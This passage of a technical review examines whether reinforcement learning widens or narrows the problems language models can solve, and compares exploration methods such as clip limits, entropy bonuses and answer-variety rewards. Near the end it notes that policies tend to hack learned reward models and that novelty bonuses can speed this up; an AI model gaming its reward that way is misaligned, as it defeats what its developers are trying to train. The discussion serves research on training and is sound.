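Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems, none of which appeared in DeepScaleR's training set, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and up to 128 attempts. The 1.5-billion-parameter models from DeepScaleR and *ProRL* both fell behind their base model somewhere between the 11th and the 63rd attempt. This undercuts *ProRL* as evidence of wider coverage in competition maths, but doesn't test its claims about other tasks. The other two models, with 7 billion parameters each, showed no significant loss, so trained models don't always fall behind within 128 attempts.

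### The problems that get lost

Yang found that training could make one problem easier and another harder, even when they started out equally difficult for the base model. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After *ProRL*'s training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. This doesn't fit the simple account, in which training sharpens the policy by making easy problems easier and hard ones harder.

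Averaged over these two problems, pass@1 rises from 11% to 41%, but pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. When k is large, even a large gain on one problem can't make up for no longer solving another.

On average, training improved performance on hard problems. Among problems the base model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, those that improved became a median of two to seven times as likely to be solved, depending on the model. The losses came from 2 to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, where the trained model's success rate fell to zero. On these problems, the trained model nearly always finished its reasoning and gave the same wrong answer, often the one the base model had given most often. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model, the trained model still failed on most of them.

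*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a possible reason why training can make a model worse at some problems. If the correct approach is rare, the policy can converge on a wrong one before it has sampled a right one. The losses should then occur on problems the base model solves only occasionally, since performance can't fall on problems it never solves.

Yang tested whether the effect persists at very large k by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO and sampling up to 4,096 responses to each of 3,000 new problems. All four trained models, including one with a weak KL penalty, fell behind the base model at around 200 responses per problem and stayed behind. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout, which agrees with Yue's result for distillation.

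*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a way to reconcile Yue's crossovers with *ProRL*'s sustained lead. As k grows, differences in pass@k depend increasingly on the hardest problems the models can solve at all. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that a crossover occurs if and only if the losses reach far enough into this group. Both results could therefore be correct for different problems and training runs.

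### Gains hidden behind losses

Even if average pass@k falls, the model may have learned to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over a set of maths problems, with eight responses per problem. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number that had been solvable no longer were.

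Between the 5th and 20th training passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. One proposed explanation is that the policy trains on problems it can already solve. A problem with a true success rate of 12.5% produces one success in eight attempts on average, which is enough for standard training to keep reinforcing correct answers to it. Raising that rate to 25% leaves pass@256 at practically 100%, whereas raising a success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts pass@256 for that problem from 23% to 40%.

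When Chen and colleagues updated the policy only on problems where all eight responses had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Each failure received a reward of −1, so training made wrong answers less likely, which can make rare correct ones more likely. GRPO would have provided no training signal on these problems.

Some problems that appear to become solvable after training were probably solvable before it, though. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. A second set of 256 attempts then has a 40% chance of containing a success, even without any training in between. Some apparent losses are noise too. The rise in average pass@256 is therefore better evidence than changes on individual problems.

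### A curriculum with a teacher's help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains beyond the base model. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they took 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20–43 problems near or just beyond that limit. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, keeping enough solvable ones for the reward to vary.

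On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the base models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, 226 became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell to 350, which implies that about 38 previously solvable cases became unsolved.

A teacher wrote the solutions that started each round, so the experiment doesn't test reinforcement learning on its own. Cai and colleagues compared the result with the base models and ordinary GRPO, but not with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, so we can't tell how much GRPO added.

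Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model Wen's team used to judge competition solutions, scored 0% at pass@1 and 16.7% at pass@256 on AIME 2024. The paper doesn't state a limit on response length. If a short limit cut off many of this model's long responses, learning to finish sooner would look like learning to solve new problems. Some of the published pass@1 figures are also inconsistent. After curriculum training, Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on MATH-500 in one table and 46.1% in another. The gains in pass@256 are promising, but they need replication with a stated and generous limit on response length.

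### Combining known skills

A model may be able to do two things separately without ever having combined them. Researchers can test this with artificial tasks, where they control which skills and combinations appear in training. In these tests, new reasoning means a new combination of familiar steps.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports mostly negative results. After reinforcement learning on separate maths skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two of the skills at once. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the one practised in training.

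Training directly on combined tasks works better. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found, as later papers recount, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary maths by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. It then tested the models on chains of three problems, which were longer than any of the combined problems in training:

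| Model size, in billions of parameters | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gains are large and consistent with a new ability to combine steps, but they don't prove one, because greater reliability on each part could also produce them. If the three parts succeed independently, raising the success rate on each from 74% to 89% is enough to raise the success rate on the whole chain from 40% to 69%.

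*Select and Improve* (2026) separates these explanations more clearly, using chained algebra problems. During fine-tuning, one model saw some two-part examples, while another learned only the individual parts. Both then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The first improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all, even though it could do each part. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and Chen's result. The two-part examples probably made longer chains succeed often enough to be reinforced. Improvement may therefore depend less on whether a model has the individual skills than on whether it ever combines them.

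Models can generalize to some new structures without worked examples. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. Models trained only with reinforcement learning could handle problems with more numbers than those in training, and trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and one lopsided type remained difficult. Measuring pass@k alone would not have shown which structures the models had learned.

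Transfer between individual and combined skills also seems uneven. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. A developer who wants a model to write proofs or coordinate several tools should therefore train it on complete multi-step tasks.

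A program can check the answers to all of these tasks. In RLHF, the policy would have to find a new combination and the reward model would have to give it a high score, even though the human comparisons used to train the reward model may contain nothing similar.

### Evidence from frontier mathematics

The models in these comparisons had at most 32 billion parameters, and the most capable systems now do things that none of them could. In September 2026, in a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had no known solution. This result makes it hard to argue that language models can only repeat reasoning that people have already written down.

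But a proof that is new to mathematicians may not be new to the base model in the sense Yue and colleagues meant. The base model might have produced it once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning might have made it common enough to find. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained Astra, so the ability could also come from pretraining, from fine-tuning on expert solutions, or from the amount of computation the system used on each problem. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run Astra's base model on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts, and then repeat the test after each stage of training.

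## What widens exploration, and what does it cost?

Training loses a solution when the policy stops sampling it, so a remedy has to keep the policy sampling rare responses long enough for them to earn a reward. Researchers have tried this by changing the update, the reward or the policy's starting point. Nearly all tested their methods with GRPO or a similar algorithm and an automatic answer checker. In RLHF, wider exploration adds the risk that the reward model will overrate what the policy finds.

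### More room for rare tokens

PPO's upper clip limit restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 but keeps the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would let rare tokens fall towards zero. At the new upper limit, a token's probability could rise from 1% to above 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. With the usual clip, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Entropy also fell quickly with the usual clip, and raising the limit kept it up.

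Raising the clip limit improved accuracy only slightly. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and added five changes one after another, which together raised its AIME 2024 score from 30 to 50. The higher clip limit raised the score from 36 to 38, though the gain from each change might have been different in another order. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from dynamic sampling, which discards problems on which the responses are all right or all wrong and draws others until the batch is full. Every problem in the batch then provides a training signal, but the policy gets no practice on problems it can't yet solve.

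The effect of the clip change also depends on the number of updates per batch. *DAPO* used 16. With only one, every ratio equals 1, so neither limit applies.

Cui and colleagues tested the higher limit on maths problems. It helped early on, but training then became unstable and accuracy declined. The 7-billion-parameter model ended at 38.8%, compared with 38.6% for ordinary GRPO, and the 32-billion-parameter model ended at 47.2%, compared with 45.8%.

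Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, propose clip limits that adapt during training and a change to the advantages that regulates entropy. They report that models trained with their methods keep producing varied outputs and remain easier to train on new tasks, a benefit that a score on the first task alone doesn't measure.

### Why a plain entropy bonus often fails

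The classic way to widen exploration is to add the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. Cui and colleagues found no coefficient that both kept entropy stable and improved the model.

One difficulty is that a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens, nearly all of which are nonsense at any given point. An even choice between two sensible tokens has an entropy of 0.69. A policy that gives one token 95% and spreads the other 5% evenly over 100,000 nonsense tokens has an entropy of 0.77, so it earns a larger entropy bonus. Even if nonsense tokens get just 0.1% of the probability at each position, 63% of 1,000-token responses will contain at least one.

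Yang and colleagues designed PAEC, published in June 2026, to avoid both problems. It measures entropy only among the tokens that make up most of the probability. It then gives each position a weight that rises with this entropy and with how close the top two candidates are in probability. High weights often fall on words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let", which tend to begin a new step. The entropy bonus is larger where the weights are higher, and an extra penalty applies only if the weighted entropy drops below a set fraction of its initial level.

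PAEC's weights and penalty both contributed to its improvement in majority voting. Removing the weights lowered its score from 41.6% to 38.3%, and removing the penalty lowered it to 38.8%. A plain entropy bonus beat GRPO by 1.5 points. For single answers, PAEC beat a bonus that adapts only its strength by just 0.3 points. Three of the five benchmarks were AIME exams, where solving one more of the 30 problems raises the score by 3.3 points.

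### Restraining the tokens that lower entropy

Cui and colleagues restrain only the few tokens that drive entropy down. For each token, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two results. Their Clip-Cov method removes the gradient from 2 tokens in 10,000, chosen at random from those whose product lies between 1 and 5. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest products and penalizes changes in their probabilities since sampling.

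To see which tokens qualify, suppose that the average log-probability is −0.4 and the average advantage is 0.

| Token | Probability | Advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain token in a successful response | 0.99 | +1 | 0.39 |
| Rare token in a successful response | 0.02 | +1 | −3.5 |
| Rare token in a failed response | 0.02 | −1 | 3.5 |

Only the rare token in the failed response falls in Clip-Cov's range. Log-probabilities can't exceed 0, so even a token with probability 1 would need an advantage above 2.5 to qualify. In this example, Clip-Cov keeps a failed response from making rare tokens rarer. This is useful if the token was a promising choice followed by a mistake, but if the token was itself the mistake, the policy will keep making it.

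Other teams tested these methods and got mixed results. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, across each team's maths benchmarks. The last row comes from *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 38.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Cui and colleagues, 32 billion | 45.8 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 30.3 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
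| Li and colleagues, 7 billion | 37.6 | – | 27.8 |

Li and colleagues used the original KL-Cov code unchanged and found it very sensitive to its settings, with occasional unstable training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the run whose accuracy collapsed almost to zero used Clip-Cov. Around the collapse, most updates contained no tokens that met Clip-Cov's criterion, so the method could do little to help the policy recover. *What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov but describes a run in which it brought an early gain before response length collapsed. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and the entropy level their methods produced, so the methods can control entropy but don't indicate what level to aim for.

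### Rewarding rare answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, show why a policy needs an incentive to keep trying different answers to unsolved problems. GRPO gives no signal when every response to a problem is wrong, but training still made the policy's answers to unsolved problems less varied, because the tendency to repeat one answer spread from the problems it had solved. Over a long run, the policy solved fewer of its training problems than the base model did with the same number of samples.

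Their remedy rewards rare final answers. If the policy has given answer $a$ to problem $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a)=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\Big\}$$

Such counts are useful for final answers because the base models gave fewer than 50 different ones per problem on average, but they would be useless for whole responses, which almost never repeat. Song and colleagues apply the update only to the reasoning tokens, to stop the policy from earning the bonus by attaching a new answer to the same reasoning.

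With this bonus, the policies solved more training problems, but only one of the two main model and dataset combinations improved clearly on new problems. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus encouraged too many repeats of wrong answers, which are unnecessary because the checker is always right and one try is enough to rule out an answer. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is +0.5 the first time an answer appears, zero the fourth time and −0.25 the sixteenth time. They also switched the bonus off when every response to a problem was correct, since it would otherwise have penalized correct answers.

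This version and another that penalizes repeats within the current batch beat GRPO at nearly every number of attempts from 1 to 32, averaged over three runs. The tests used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition maths. But the bonus can't distinguish two methods that lead to the same answer, and most chat replies have no short final answer to count.

### Rewarding a set of responses

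Orney and colleagues reward variety in the methods themselves. In Poly-EPO, published in April 2026, a language model groups the responses to a problem by reasoning strategy. The training program then forms sets of $n$ responses and scores each set by its average reward times its variety:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i)\Big)\times\frac{\text{number of different strategies}}{n}$$

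A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. Suppose the policy writes four responses, and the program forms all four possible sets of three. Responses 1 and 2 solve the problem with algebra, response 3 tries algebra and fails, and response 4 tries geometry and fails.

| Set | Average reward | Variety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
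| 1, 2, 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.44 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.22 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.22 |

The average score is 0.28. Responses 1, 2 and 4 each belong to sets that average 0.30, so their advantages are about +0.02, while response 3 has an advantage of −0.06. The failed attempt at geometry gets as much credit as the correct solutions, whereas GRPO would give it the same advantage as the failed attempt at algebra. The policy therefore keeps trying geometry and may eventually get it right.

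If response 3 is also correct, the geometry attempt has an advantage of +0.03 and the three correct solutions have −0.01 each. The update then makes the policy slightly less accurate for the sake of variety. If all four responses fail, every set scores zero, so the method does not help with problems the policy never solves.

A simpler alternative adds a variety bonus of $\lambda d$ to each response's own reward, where $d$ measures the response's variety from 0 to 1 (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in GAE). A wrong response then has a positive advantage only if its variety exceeds the average by more than $p/\lambda$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. At $\lambda = 0.5$, no wrong response can meet this condition once the policy succeeds more than half the time.

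Orney and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 53,000 maths problems, with eight responses per problem. Under GRPO, the number of strategies among correct responses began to fall after about 200 steps. It stayed roughly flat with the simple bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. The same small model classified the strategies both in training and in this measurement, so the policy may partly have learned what that model classifies as different. The pass@k results don't depend on those classifications. Across six maths benchmarks, models trained with GRPO or the simple bonus fell behind the base model from as few as 32 attempts, while Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%.

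### Starting closer to a success

Neither a higher clip limit nor a variety bonus can reinforce a success that never occurs. Including part of a solution in the prompt can make success likely enough to occur during training. In the earlier example of a six-step solution with a 10% chance at each step, the policy succeeds on average once in a million attempts. If the prompt includes the first four steps, it succeeds once in a hundred. If the prompt includes five, eight attempts have a 57% chance of containing a success.

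Training can therefore work backwards from the end of a known solution. Once the policy gets each of the last two steps right 90% of the time, the prompt can include only the first three steps. Each attempt then has an 8% chance of success, so at least one of eight attempts succeeds about half the time. More steps are removed from the prompt until the policy solves the whole problem by itself.

Complete demonstrations change what the policy samples. In *Select and Improve*, the policy learned longer chains with a few two-part examples and did not improve at all without them. Cai and colleagues' curriculum also relied on a teacher's solutions. But a person or a stronger model must already have solved the problem. Hints also seem to work less well once a policy has settled on a wrong answer, as on the problems that Yang's models could no longer solve after training.

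### When the reward model is wrong about what is new

A learned reward model may give a high score to an unfamiliar wrong response, whereas a reliable answer checker would reject it, wasting only the computation. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that as the policy changes, the reward model has to score responses further and further from its training data. Exploration speeds this up because it is meant to produce such responses.

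Suppose 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar responses are all equally good, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the familiar ones and 1 on the unfamiliar ones. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring familiar response is overrated by about 0.5 points on average, and the highest-scoring unfamiliar one by about 2.5. PPO will therefore tend to reinforce an unfamiliar response even though it is no better than the familiar ones. A novelty bonus can speed up reward hacking because it makes the policy try more unfamiliar responses and adds to their scores.

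The arbitrary zero point of a learned reward model's scores causes another problem for set-based rewards. Poly-EPO multiplies a set's average reward by its variety, which makes sense only if rewards can't be negative. If a set's average score is −1, raising its variety from 1/3 to 1 lowers the product from −0.33 to −1, so the policy learns to avoid variety. A developer would first have to rescale the scores, and the choice of scale would determine how much quality the policy gives up for variety.

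If the reward model's uncertainty can be estimated, it can either lower the score or raise it. The values below are invented.

| | Estimated score | Uncertainty | Caution: score minus uncertainty | Optimism: score plus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar response | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar response | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The reward model ensembles described earlier were mostly cautious, penalizing uncertainty. This protects against overrated responses but may keep the policy from ever learning that an unfamiliar response is excellent. An optimistic approach rewards uncertainty, which encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses. This is safe only if people then judge those responses, because a frozen reward model would keep rewarding any it overrated. The two approaches can also be combined, with an optimistic policy generating responses for people to label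 and a cautious one generating responses for users. Like iterated RLHF, this combination needs a steady supply of labels.

### Optimism with a guarantee

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) builds optimism into an online version of DPO. In each round, the current policy and the reference model each write a response to a prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. The new policy then minimizes the DPO loss plus one extra term:

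$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{XPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\alpha\,\log\pi(\tilde y)$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the reference model's response and α sets the strength of exploration. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already gives. By the formula for $\pi^*$, if π is optimal for some reward, it beats the reference model on the KL-regularized objective by $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. A policy that rarely gives the reference model's responses therefore implies that much better ones exist, which is why the term is optimistic. If the labelers' choices contradict this, the DPO loss rises and corrects the policy.

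Xie and colleagues prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy from a limited number of comparisons, even if the reference model almost never gives good responses. The number of comparisons needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, and a measure of how widely those policies' responses differ. It also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that the optimal policy is among the candidates, that no candidate's probabilities differ too much from the reference model's, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. In a preliminary experiment, the method needed less data than versions of DPO without the extra term.

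The guarantee concerns the number of labels and leaves out computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) address this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They measure how well the base model covers good responses by

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the optimal policy always gives one response that the base model gives once in a million attempts, $C$ is a million. If an algorithm can access the model only by sampling from it, its worst-case running time provably grows with $C$, even when very few labels would be enough. A better exploration rule can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but the algorithm must still sample many times to find a response that the base model almost never produces.

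The proof assumes a simplified model in which a response's log-probability depends linearly on fixed features, up to a normalizing constant. Under further assumptions, exploring token by token can replace the need to cover whole responses with the need to cover single choices. In the six-step example, that would mean finding one good option in ten at each step instead of one complete solution in a million. Demonstrations reduce $C$ itself by making good responses more likely.

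### Large k, larger models and other tasks

Li and colleagues tested one exploration method on several model sizes and on tasks other than maths. The method changes GRPO's advantages to give more credit to responses the policy generated with less confidence, measured on the least certain fifth of each response's tokens. The table shows averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Metric | Base model | GRPO | Adjusted advantages |
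|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 | 23.6 | 37.6 | 43.3 |
| | Pass@32 | 57.1 | 54.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pass@1 | 23.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| | Pass@32 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Pass@1 | 46.3 | 49.4 | 58.3 |
| | Pass@32 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 78.3 |

The gains over GRPO are still substantial at 32 billion parameters. But 32 attempts are too few to show that the method makes more problems solvable, since some of Yang's trained models fell behind their base model only after about 200 attempts. The smallest model here leads its base model by one point at 32 attempts. Like many current models, it had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

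Outside maths, accuracy improved more than coverage. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the method raised average accuracy from 34.9% to 36.5%, but pass@16 only from 53.8% to 54.1%. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths scored 42.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 38.9% after GRPO.

None of these experiments combines an exploration method with PPO, a critic and a reward model trained on human comparisons. *DAPO* avoided learned reward models because policies tend to hack them, and also dropped the KL penalty. The higher clip limit would be easy to add to RLHF, since PPO uses the same clip, but its effect on reward hacking is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to train policies with and without the higher limit and have people judge responses throughout training, especially unfamiliar ones that the reward model scores highly.
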